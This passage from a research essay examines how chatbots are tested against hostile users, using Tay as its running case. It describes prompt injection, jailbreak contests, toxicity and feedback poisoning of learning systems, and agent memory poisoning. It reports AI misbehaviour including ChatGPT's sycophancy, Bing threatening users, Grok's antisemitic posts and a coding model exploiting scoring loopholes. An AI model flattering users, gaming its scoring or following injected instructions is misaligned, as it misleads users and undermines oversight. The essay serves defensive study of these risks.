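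The workers also improved with practice. The odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15 per cent with each further message in a conversation and by about 4 per cent with each further task. Over 14 messages, the 15 per cent rise compounds to more than a fivefold increase in the odds. Xu and colleagues didn't expect the same pattern in ordinary conversations, where nobody is looking for the bot's weaknesses. Longer sessions with cooperative users therefore can't replace sessions with hostile ones.

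Partway through the study, the researchers changed the instructions and advised workers to ask open questions about sensitive subjects instead of using obvious profanity. The odds of an unsafe reply rose by about a fifth according to the people who later checked the labels, and doubled according to the workers themselves, while the workers' own messages became less offensive. One piece of general advice, followed by the whole group, had made its members more effective and harder to spot, and the instructions on /pol/ were even more specific.

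Xu and colleagues then compared how often different bots replied safely to two sets of 180 prompts, one from the hostile conversations and one, which they called non-adversarial, from the Wikipedia comments. BlenderBot, a leading chatbot of the time, replied safely to only 55 per cent of the hostile set when it had no filter. With filters that hadn't been trained on these attacks, the figure was 83.9 per cent at best. On the Wikipedia set, the filtered bots replied safely between 97.8 and 98.3 per cent of the time. A developer who had run only the Wikipedia test would have expected about one unsafe reply in 50, but would have got about one in six from people trying to provoke the bot.

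The Wikipedia set is an odd stand-in for cooperative users because it came from a collection made for identifying personal attacks. Friendly chat would probably have given the filtered bots an even better, and therefore more misleading, score. Ordinary users are not all friendly, either. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that one in ten conversations with a bot may contain unprovoked abuse, though this is abuse of the bot rather than an attempt to make it abuse somebody else.

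The best filter, which the researchers had trained on hostile conversations, raised the share of safe replies in the hostile set to 94.4 per cent. They asked whether a failure rate of 5.6 per cent was acceptable for a public bot, but did not answer the question. At that rate, a bot that received 3,000 hostile messages would send about 170 unsafe replies.

Even that may be optimistic. To compare the bots fairly, Xu and colleagues tested each one on the same fixed conversations, which workers had held earlier with a range of bots, so nobody could reword a message after the new filter refused it. A fixed set of attacks can show whether a filter stops methods people have already used, but it leaves out the adaptation that made the first experiment so difficult for its classifier.

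### Ordinary testers and red-teamers compared

Both Facebook experiments used chatbots and classifiers that are now several years old. In November 2025 NIST published a newer comparison, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), a pilot in which ordinary people and red-teamers tried the same seven applications from five organisations. The applications had mild tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning a meal that respected somebody's diet, or giving accurate travel advice.

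The ordinary testers used each application for its intended purpose and then filled in a questionnaire, which included a question about whether they had had "a positive experience". Lee used the same words to describe the aim of Tay's stress tests. The red-teamers were told to break the application's rules, and they reported in their questionnaire how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. NIST also tested each application with a short list of scripted prompts.

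Annotators read the conversations and judged, among other things, whether the application had broken its rules. The table gives the rule-breaking scores that NIST (2025) published for three of the applications. Scores run up to 10, and higher scores mean more risk. NIST warns against comparing applications with each other, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| Application's task | Ordinary testers | Red-teamers | Scripted prompts |
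|---|---|---|---|
| Travel advice | 3.42 | 3.87 | 3.00 |
| Television without spoilers | 3.26 | 5.40 | 5.00 |
| Meal planning | 2.50 | 4.24 | 5.33 |

The red-teamers scored higher than the ordinary testers in all three cases. The gap was small for travel advice, perhaps because people type similar questions whether they want accurate directions or false ones. It was larger where a user had to push for the forbidden result, as with spoilers.

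In meal planning, however, the scripted prompts scored higher than the red-teamers, so hostile people don't always find the most problems. The script included questions about nut allergies, coeliac disease and raw meat, so its writers had evidently thought about where a meal planner might go wrong. NIST also counted it as a violation when an application withheld information it should have given, and cooperative users are well placed to notice such omissions.

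NIST's overall score for the television application covers usefulness as well as broken rules. Ordinary testers gave a worse result than red-teamers, at 4.29 against 3.55, although annotators judged the two groups' conversations about equally risky. Most of the difference came from the ordinary testers' answers to the questionnaire. They wanted to learn about a television series, so they could tell when the application didn't help. A company still needs such testers, but it can't use their verdict to predict what red-teamers will find.

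The pilot was small, and none of its tasks involved offensive speech or a public audience. Its red-teamers worked in separate sessions with an application, so the pilot measured the effect of hostile intent without the copying that multiplied that effect on Twitter.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Researchers have made some progress on the crowd's second advantage, its greater number of attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, asked in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* whether a developer can predict failures too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so a question that it refuses today may get a harmful answer on the hundredth attempt. The researchers call the chance that a question produces the bad behaviour its *elicitation probability*. This gives a developer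 more information than a pass does, because a question with a chance of one in 100 is much more worrying than one with a chance of one in a billion, even if both passed the test.

The researchers start with the elicitation probability of every question in a test. They take the ten highest and check how quickly the worst case gets worse as the number of questions grows. After a suitable transformation of the probabilities, the points lie roughly on a straight line, as extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, predicts for many kinds of data. The researchers then extend this line to a far larger number of questions. For example, they use the worst 1 per cent and the worst 0.1 per cent of a 1,000-question test to estimate how bad the worst question in 100,000 will be.

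The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another AI model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, so they could make a forecast from a small sample and check it against a large one. When they went from 900 requests to 90,000, the forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 per cent of the time. That is a wide margin, but these probabilities can differ by far more. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and over all the sizes the researchers tried, this method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for a simpler method.

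The method assumes that the questions in the test and the questions after release come from the same source, in the same proportions, and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues studied only a change in the number of questions, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their questions to the model. They hope that past use will often resemble future use, so that a developer can sample old queries or run a small trial with the public. Tay's past use would not have resembled its future use, because it moved from invited testers to Twitter.

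One of the paper's experiments suggests how much the source of the inputs can matter. Two AI models, one stronger and one cheaper, wrote attacks on the same target. In one plotted example, the stronger model's worst attack was more effective than the cheaper one's, and the gap widened as the number of attacks grew. A developer who had tested with only the cheaper model would have underestimated the stronger one's worst attack, by a growing margin as attacks increased. A student in a user study and a regular on /pol/ may well differ more than those two models did.

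The method would probably have missed Tay's echo command even with the right users. It depends on near misses, which are questions that nearly always get a safe answer but occasionally don't. If the command was a scripted rule, as Thomas thought, there would have been few near misses to find. The bot nearly always posted a user's exact words when given the command phrase and almost never did otherwise, however often a tester repeated the question. A tester who never typed the phrase would therefore have seen no upward trend to extrapolate.

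Jones and colleagues also suggest making forecasts while a system is in public use, from the questions people are asking. This would make the method less sensitive to a change of users, because the new users' questions would enter the data as they were asked. It could give good warning of a danger that builds up over days. On Tay's first afternoon, however, Microsoft could have found the echo command in the data only after somebody had used it, and the instructions were public five minutes later.

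## How can a system that keeps learning from its users be tested before release?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the users change but the bot doesn't. A bot that learns online also changes, so a test result applies only to the version tested, and users may be talking to a rather different version a day later. Microsoft advertised Tay as a bot that learns this way. Users probably dictated most of Tay's worst posts through the echo command, so learning may have had little to do with them. The design still carried the risk that Tay would change after testing, and deleting the echo command wouldn't have removed that risk.

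### One test, two outcomes

Online learning follows a simple rule:

next state = current state, changed by the latest input

The learning process can be written as s(t+1) = U(s(t), x(t)), where s is everything that determines how the bot replies, x is the message a user has just sent, and U is the learning method. A test before release examines the starting state, s(0). The state after 1,000 messages depends on s(0), U and all 1,000 messages, and sometimes on their order.

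For a small example, let the state be a single number, the chance that the bot gives a hateful answer to a particular question. Before release it is 0.1 per cent. Testers switch learning off and ask the question 100 times. There is about a 90 per cent chance that they see no hateful answer at all, in which case the bot passes. The company then releases two identical copies with learning switched on. Each message moves the number a hundredth of the way towards 1 if the message is hateful, or towards 0 if it is friendly:

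s(t+1) = s(t) + 0.01 × (x(t) − s(t)), where x is 1 for a hateful message and 0 for a friendly one

The first copy gives a hateful answer 0.04 per cent of the time after 100 friendly messages, while the second does so 63 per cent of the time after 100 hateful ones. The test result was accurate for both copies at release, but it no longer describes the second copy's behaviour.

Real audiences send a mix of friendly and hateful messages. If 10 per cent of messages are hateful, the number drifts towards 10 per cent, covering half the distance in about 69 messages. Making each step ten times smaller stretches this to 693 messages, which gives the company more time to notice, but the bot ends up in the same place. In this example, repair also takes longer than damage, because the second copy would need 413 friendly messages to get back below 1 per cent.

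Testers can't examine every state a bot might reach, but they can measure how it changes as it learns. They can give a copy of the bot a known share of hostile input, let it learn, and record how far and how quickly its behaviour changes. They can then try to undo the change.

### How far hostile input moves a system

*A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of test on two small chatbots, a version of Facebook's BlenderBot and a bot that the researchers had trained on everyday dialogues. Other chatbots played the users, which avoided exposing people to abuse, and a hostile program joined a chosen share of the conversations. The researchers then retrained each bot on what its users had said and gave it harmless messages to answer. The table shows the percentage of each bot's replies that were toxic when the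 researchers used the most effective hostile program they tried.

| Share of conversations with hostile input | Researchers' own bot | BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 3.42 | 2.66 |
| 30% | 21.98 | 7.60 |

The true figures are probably higher, because the program that counted toxic replies missed about a third of them on its own test. The rate of toxic replies also grew faster than the hostile share. A tester who measured the researchers' bot at a 1 per cent hostile share and multiplied the result by 30 would have predicted 3.6 per cent toxic replies at a 30 per cent share, but the measured rate was 22 per cent. BlenderBot gave fewer toxic replies at the highest share, which Weeks and colleagues attribute to its training on conversations chosen for traits such as empathy.

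The kind of hostility also made a large difference. When the hostile program used stock insults unrelated to the conversation, the toxic share at 30 per cent was only 1.5 per cent for the researchers' bot and 0.6 per cent for BlenderBot. A company that tests its bot with a list of swear words could therefore become far too confident in it. *Optimus* (2025), which proposes a defence for chatbots in training, uses the same two measurements, the toxic share going in and coming out. It also counts replies that merely agree with a toxic message, which a search for offensive words would miss.

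Many companies now train their models on users' votes on replies as well as on their words. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what one ordinary user could do with prompts and votes alone. They mixed hostile votes with ordinary feedback and retrained a language model of modest size on the mixture. In one experiment, they tried to make the model accept false financial news. Before the attack, it chose the false statement over a true one 34 per cent of the time. After retraining with 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, it did so 73 per cent of the time.

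In the toy example, a hostile share of about 1 per cent could never have moved the bot beyond about 1 per cent. Hillel and colleagues, however, found that the number of hostile examples mattered more than their share. They attribute this to the hostile examples all pushing the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback pushes in many unrelated directions and so doesn't cancel them out. If that is right, a company can't count on millions of friendly users to outweigh a few hundred hostile ones, and testers need to vary the number of hostile examples separately from their share. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check for damage would have found nothing.

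The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. It usually went back to what it had known before. Even when half of 10,000 examples were hostile, it repeated the planted claim in only 16 per cent of its answers. Computer code was an exception, and the model wrote a planted security flaw into 60 per cent of its solutions. A second training method also had a far smaller effect. The experiments used openly available models, and commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't examine.

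### How long the test must run

Some learning systems improve before they get worse. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had a very small language model attempt 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night the model trained on that day's attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. Kongsilp repeated this 127 times, on the shop and on a customer-service benchmark, with different judges and runs lasting up to a year.

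With a judge that knew the true outcome, the model's score in the shop rose from 13 out of 100 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, a company that ran a one-week trial would have approved a system that was about to fail. The model averaged 55 after a week but only 27 by the end of the second. In the year-long runs, where it also heard the customer's reaction, its average peaked at 52 around day 6 and finished at 5.

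Another experiment resembled the toy example with its two copies. The judge was now a separate program that read the simulated customers' reactions, and five runs began with the same model. After two weeks, two runs scored 55 and 57. The other three had fallen to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. That night, each of the three had learned from one to three failed attempts that the judge counted as successes because the customers, none of them hostile, had warmly thanked the bot for trying.

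Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. Four of the next five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but the fifth fell to 0 after the system learned from a single polite failure. A tester who ran the system only once would probably have missed this collapse, so a learning system needs several trials from the same starting point.

The model was tiny by commercial standards, Kongsilp wrote the shop's simulated customers, and the score mostly reflected whether the model completed a purchase. A larger model might be much harder to disrupt. However, across 97 two-week runs in the shop, a larger share of failed attempts among the lessons was closely associated with a lower final score (rank correlation −0.81). This result should be useful more widely, because testers can inspect a sample of what a system is about to learn without waiting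 for its behaviour to change.

### Delaying what the system learns

The simplest defence is to stop users' input from changing the public system straight away. The company stores and reviews the input, trains a private copy of the system on it, and tests that copy before releasing it. The public system does not change between updates, so ordinary tests can measure how it behaves.

In August 2022, Meta, Facebook's parent company, opened a chatbot to adults in the United States. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) wanted it to improve by talking to the public, and in *BlenderBot 3* they mention Tay as a case in which some of that public was adversarial. Users could mark each reply with a thumbs up or down and say what was wrong with it, but the researchers wrote that "the model is not updated online" and that training would take place later in large batches. A separate safety program and a list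 of keywords checked both the user's message and the bot's draft reply, and the bot changed the subject if either looked unsafe. If Tay had worked like this, /pol/ users could not have taught it to insult somebody else that evening, though they might still have used the echo command.

The delay can be much shorter. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. Each version must first pass a set of tests. Nobody can read billions of words of user data in five hours, so programs have to do nearly all the review. The paper discusses loopholes that the model exploited in its scoring, but not users who might try to corrupt the model.

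Review can also fail when there is plenty of time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to its training signals, and it believes that these votes, which can favour agreeable answers, contributed to the problem. The new version did well in prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update. Both its users and the people whose approval it relied on were cooperative. Favourable tests with cooperative people had similarly reassured Microsoft about Tay nine years earlier.

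Users also must not be able to influence the material used for review. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) studies a system that turns feedback into written rules for itself and keeps a new rule only if it improves results on a set of check questions. Poisoned feedback repeatedly produced bad rules, but the system kept none of them when the answers to the check questions were clean. When 5, 10 or 20 per cent of those answers were also poisoned, it adopted a bad rule. A company that takes its check questions from recent user conversations could easily let poisoned answers in.

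A company could avoid these problems by never learning from users, but it would lose useful corrections. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found that a model fixed significantly more of the targeted problems when it revised its answers with users' feedback than without it. But when only the feedback had made the right correction possible, language models acting as judges often preferred the worse answer. A company that leaves review to such a judge may discard the lessons that make user feedback worth collecting. Tests of a review process should therefore count the good lessons it rejects as well as the bad ones it lets through.

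### Deciding whom to learn from

A company can also limit how much any one person teaches the system, which works well against a persistent individual. If each account had been allowed at most five examples, the single user in the financial news experiment could not have supplied 100.

Twenty people could have, though. The busiest threads on /pol/ had a median of 134 posters, who could supply 670 examples at five each. Some people would also open extra accounts. A limit that looks strict in a test with one attacker may do little against a crowd, so testers should raise the number of hostile accounts until the defence fails.

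A system can try to work out which users are trustworthy. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues tested several ways to do this as part of the research behind BlenderBot 3. They took messages from the earlier Facebook experiment in which workers had tried to fool a classifier, and divided them among imaginary users with about ten messages each. "Helpers" labelled their messages correctly as safe or unsafe, while "trolls" mislabelled theirs 80 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a new classifier on 200 of these labelled messages and measured its errors on correctly labelled ones.

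The error rate was 4 per cent with only helpers and rose to 31 per cent when half the users were trolls. Removing every bad label by hand would have lowered it to 8 per cent, still above the original 4 per cent because there would have been less data.

Most of the defences flagged a message as suspicious if its label disagreed with the prediction of a model trained on other messages from the same collection. Discarding suspicious messages individually reduced the error to 19 per cent. The best method also discarded every message from users who disagreed too often, which reduced the error to 12 per cent. Trolls tend to be repeat offenders, so their other messages help to identify them. With no trolls present, this method raised the error only from 4 to 5 per cent.

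None of the defences reduced the errors caused by what Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls", who send only carefully worded abuse and always label it safe. With no defence, the error rate was 21 per cent. The method that had worked best against ordinary trolls raised it to 28 per cent, and discarding whole users without checking individual messages raised it to 38 per cent. The researchers suspect this was partly because the model had no correctly labelled examples of such abuse to compare with the trolls' labels.

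A crowd that wants a bot to accept abuse would probably behave more like these trolls than like people who mislabel messages at random. Its members would also agree with one another, which could make honest users look like the outliers. Ju and colleagues didn't test a crowd that adapted to the defence. Weeks and colleagues found that attackers who adapted could considerably weaken the filters meant to keep toxic messages out of training.

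Judging users by their whole record again identified trolls better than judging each message alone when tested on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's public conversations. Ju and colleagues trained each classifier only once, so their results don't show whether mistakes would build up over repeated rounds of learning, though Kongsilp's collapsed runs suggest that they can.

### Going back to a saved version

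A company that keeps old versions of its system can restore one when learning goes wrong. In the toy example, this repairs the second copy at once, without 413 friendly messages. It also works when nobody knows what caused the damage, as long as somebody notices the damage and knows which version was sound.

Before release, a company can measure how long recovery takes by corrupting a private copy and timing its restoration. OpenAI finished releasing its flattering update on a Friday and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday began a full return to the previous version, a careful operation on a very large service that took about 24 hours. At its average rate, Tay would have posted another 144,000 tweets in that time, so a public bot also needs a switch that stops it immediately while engineers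 restore the old version.

Restoring an earlier version of the model may not remove the hostile input if the system also keeps a memory. Many AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, save notes from one job and consult them in later ones. Those notes are part of the state in the update rule, and they can change the agent's behaviour without any retraining.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that a single hostile note can influence an agent for a long time, and that agents which save and consult notes more readily are easier to exploit. It also reports that existing defences against prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are hidden in text that an agent reads, don't cover attacks on memory. A test that ends with the conversation would miss the delayed effect, so testers need to plant hostile input in one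 session and look for its influence in later ones, including other users' sessions if the memory is shared.

It is harder to say how likely such attacks are to succeed in practice. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier study claimed to get hostile notes into memory more than 95 per cent of the time, and to change the agent's behaviour as intended more than 70 per cent of the time on most of its data sets. But that study largely used idealised conditions. There is also little evidence yet about what would stop the attacks. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes defences designed for them as an emerging area with limited work.

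## Do large groups of recruited attackers find what the public will find?

Since 2023, companies and governments have invited thousands of people to attack AI systems under controlled conditions. Unlike most people in a user study, these recruits want the system to fail, and together they try far more attacks than a small team could. They nearly always find failures, but it is much less certain that they find the ones the public would, because a contest's rules shape what people look for and may forbid them to share what they find.

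### The main contests

The Generative Red Team Challenge took place in August 2023 at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Participants attacked models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record that about 2,500 people queued before the challenge opened and that one of the organising groups flew in 220 students from 18 states.

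Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, ran a larger contest with the UK government's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Participants signed up on Gray Swan's Arena, a website where anyone can attack AI models for prizes. Zou, Lin and colleagues published the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Dziemian, Lin and colleagues describe a follow-up on the same site in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). In March 2026, Stormrae, a company that pays its prizes in cryptocurrency, announced the results of its own contest (Stormrae, 2026).

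| Event | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 31 | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations | 2,702 | Three graphics processors worth $4,500 each |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | $171,800 |
| Gray Swan follow-up | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | $40,000 |
| Stormrae | 14,959 | 64,526 | 5 | Over $28,000 |

A success at DEF CON could be quite minor. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks. One task was to make a model get its arithmetic wrong. Judges accepted 42 per cent of submitted conversations. The slides give 45.39 per cent, but that doesn't match their own totals. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reported that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their rules. Both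 can be true because a chatbot doesn't break its rules by getting a sum wrong.

The organisers gave contestants a handout on known methods of attack, so nobody had to start from scratch. Their later report, whose summary appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), found that the most successful approaches were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. It also warned that innocent users might get false answers just by telling a model what they believed.

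People in Gray Swan's 2025 contest attacked AI agents doing 44 simulated jobs. One agent was a medical clerk with access to patient records, and contestants tried to make it reveal another patient's records. All 22 models failed at every kind of task that contestants attempted with them. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* gives the rules, which rewarded people for the number of different failures they found and for being first. Contestants had to write their attacks by hand and keep them private until 30 days after the event.

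Contestants in the follow-up had the harder task of hiding instructions in material that an agent would read, such as an email, and getting the agent to carry out a harmful action without letting its user notice. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Stormrae's figures come from its own press release. Contestants paid for each attempt to attack a single agent that controlled a pot of money, and 70 per cent of the fees went into the pot. They made about four attempts each, compared with roughly 900 each in Gray Swan's 2025 contest. The low success rate may mean that the agent was well defended, but people who pay for each attempt also give up sooner than people who can try for free, as anyone could with Tay.

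None of these organisers reports how long it took to find the first serious failure. Gray Swan used speed to break ties, so it must have recorded when each attack succeeded. Zou and colleagues report that nearly all the agents broke their rules on most tasks within 10 to 100 queries, but those queries were attacks that had already worked during the contest. The figure shows how fast an agent fails once good attacks are circulating, as they were for Tay after 16:55, not how long a crowd needs to find the first one.

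Such contests have become routine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the AI developer Reflection, says that Gray Swan repeated the follow-up several times up to August 2026. In October, Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge. The Beam report also describes a three-week bounty, still running when the report was published, in which people attack agents in the form customers use rather than in a simulation.

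### Anthropic's recruits and the public

Anthropic came closest to comparing recruits with the public directly when it tested a new defence on one group and then the other. The defence was a set of classifiers meant to stop its model Claude from answering dangerous questions. Anthropic wanted to know whether anybody could find a universal *jailbreak*, a single way past such safeguards that would work on every question in a set.

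Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in the first round, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and nobody found one.

Anthropic then put a version online for anyone to attack from 3 to 10 February 2025, according to The Decoder (2025). An unofficial summary, also called *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that 339 people had more than 300,000 interactions with it. The defence held for five days. By the end, four people had passed all eight levels of the demonstration, and one of them had a universal jailbreak.

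So the public found within a week something that recruits had not found in two months. This is the best evidence that a large recruited group can miss a serious weakness, but the two rounds weren't equal. The public had to get through eight questions instead of ten, and the recruits had attacked a prototype that may not have been the version that went online. The public may also have spent more time, since its 300,000 interactions would add up to more than 3,000 hours if they averaged over 36 seconds each.

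Anthropic kept using recruits. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, thank red-teamers, the bug-bounty company HackerOne, and British and American government institutes for testing a later version. Using recruits again seems reasonable, because the first round showed that a universal jailbreak was hard to find. Anthropic would have been wrong only if it had concluded that none existed.

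### Two public launches

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and users soon found that it could insult and threaten them and talk about its own consciousness. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* reports that Microsoft had apparently tried the bot in India and Indonesia from November 2022. That month, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that it had become "very rude" after he praised another AI, and had told him that nobody would listen to him or believe him. A second user described similar replies from December. These posts show that a trial with ordinary users had already produced the behaviour, although Sarah Bird's remark that users completed its testing might suggest that only the public could have brought it out. The posts don't prove that anyone on the Bing team read them. After the launch, Microsoft limited how much people could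 chat with the bot, since it seemed to go wrong mostly in long conversations.

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X (formerly Twitter), is a closer parallel to Tay. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler in public replies. Musk said it had been too compliant with users' prompts. A few days later xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code around the model. It said the update had been live for about 16 hours and had made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones. If xAI was right, no contest before Grok's original launch could have found the fault, because the update didn't exist yet.

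Microsoft needed to act on what its testers had seen, and xAI needed to test the update. Recruiting more attackers would therefore not have been the obvious remedy in either case.

### What counts as a success

Most of Tay's worst tweets would not have counted under Gray Swan's 2025 rules, which required the model itself to generate most of the harmful content. This is a sensible rule for a contest, since people could otherwise win prizes by getting a model to copy out something they had written. But users got Tay to do exactly that. A contestant who found the echo command would have earned nothing by reporting it, so Microsoft might never have heard about it.

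The same problem arises whenever organisers decide in advance what to look for. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic's first round counted only a universal jailbreak. He thought that a method which worked on some of the ten questions would also have shown a worrying gap. He was right, but a narrow goal is useful because everyone can agree whether somebody has reached it, and Anthropic was specifically worried about people who could repeatedly get dangerous help with one method. The goal does limit what Anthropic could conclude from a round without a winner, since the testers may have found many lesser failures.

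*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues more broadly that the practice remains "narrowly focused on technical vulnerabilities" in AI models. The paper describes red-teaming as a critical-thinking exercise, with roots in military war games, that should examine whether a whole plan is sound. For Tay, that would have meant asking whether a bot with "zero chill" should answer any stranger on Twitter, a question that contestants given a list of target behaviours would not have been asked.

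Microsoft now has its own red team, which tries to test more than the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the team's work as imitating real attacks on complete systems, which would include scripted rules like the one that probably produced Tay's echo. The paper also acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current red-teaming works. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, praised the 2024 DEF CON event for paying more attention to process and rigour, but still asked whether companies were mostly just trying out prompts.

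### Who takes part, and why

A person who wants a prize or a job may behave differently from one who enjoys upsetting people. The 2025 contest offered prizes, and the top ten contestants also got fast-tracked interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute. Contestants who hoped to work there had a strong reason to keep to the rules.

But the money was fairly small for most people. Shared equally among 2,000 contestants, the 2025 prizes would have come to about $86 each, less than the $100 a person had to earn before Gray Swan would pay out. Many contestants must have had other reasons for taking part. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a profile of Gray Swan in Bosnian, describes a 23-year-old security engineer who began breaking models because he sometimes found it funny to watch them fail. He entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year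 and earned $10,000. His original motive resembles that of the people on /pol/ who laughed at Tay's replies.

The difference in motive probably matters more after an attacker's first success than before it. Gray Swan gave contestants no extra points for breaking the same model on the same task twice, so they moved on, but Tay's users had no such reason to stop. A contest can therefore show that a failure is possible, but not how often a hostile crowd would repeat it or what the crowd would choose to make the bot say.

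Contestants also choose what to work on. At DEF CON, they held 2,350 conversations trying to extract a hidden credit card number, but only 191 about whether a model had overcorrected for a minority group. Testing for overcorrection takes more patience and judgement than extracting a number, which is a puzzle with an obvious answer. A company that saw few reports of overcorrection might wrongly conclude that its model rarely did it.

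Anyone may join the Arena, but those who do have heard about the site and like this sort of challenge, so a speaker in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, exaggerated in claiming that it tests models against "essentially the whole world of red-teamers". The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) called existing red-teaming "mostly Western-focused". To help correct this, Singapore's government recruited more than 350 people in nine countries to test four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). A crowd will miss a good deal in a language if nobody in it speaks the language or knows its insults.

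People who test for hateful output have to read it, and often write it, perhaps for weeks. The people a slur targets may be the best at recognising it, and so bear more of the burden. Having chatbots play the hostile users, as Weeks and colleagues did, reduces this burden but only partly replaces human testers. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, 2024), an earlier version of the Microsoft paper, includes among its lessons that automation can help cover more risks and that the human element is crucial.

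### The effect of secrecy

Gray Swan made contestants keep their attacks private, which removed the copying that did Tay so much harm. It had good reasons for the rule. A published attack could hurt people before the developers had fixed the weakness, and a contest in which everyone copied the leader would waste most participants' time. The rule also protects the prizes for being first.

In the follow-up contest, Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of successful attacks that differed by only a few words. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all from one person, and together they worked on 9 models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. If this person had posted the wording on a message board during the contest, hundreds of others could have used it that day.

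After the contest, the researchers tested a kind of copying by running 2,679 successful attacks, unchanged, against every model in it. Just over half worked on the most vulnerable model, and 2.5 per cent worked on Claude Opus 4.5. But members of a hostile crowd would adapt a published attack when it failed and post the improved version, and neither the contest nor the replay included this exchange.

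Research has thus studied how hostile crowds search for attacks separately from how they copy them. During the contest, people look for attacks but don't share them. Computers copy attacks after it ends, without looking for new ones. On /pol/, the same people searched and copied at the same time.

### The charge of security theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed recent exercises and the research on them, and found no settled view of what red-teaming means or what part it should play in regulation. They accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them.

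The charge is strongest when a company mentions red-teaming without giving details, as Lee did when he listed Tay's tests. It is weaker against the contests described here, whose organisers have published their numbers and, in Gray Swan's case, the rules. Anyone can see from those rules, for instance, that an echo command wouldn't count.

Public contests can do more than find faults. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) discusses them as a way to make people more aware of how AI systems fail and to bring in communities' concerns. The DEF CON report argues that when testing happens only inside companies, the makers decide both what their models should do and whether they do it. Public contests let outsiders examine the models too, even if they find nothing that the company's staff had missed.

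Contests are hard to compare because organisers count different things. Gray Swan's 2025 contest recorded 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4 per cent, but Zou and colleagues give an average success rate of 12.7 per cent because they divide by user sessions. The 42 per cent at DEF CON is a share of the conversations that people chose to submit, presumably because they thought they had won. As a share of all conversations, it would be about 15 per cent. DEF CON's contestants also faced a mix of research models with little safety training and commercial services with extra layers of protection, none labelled with a company's name.

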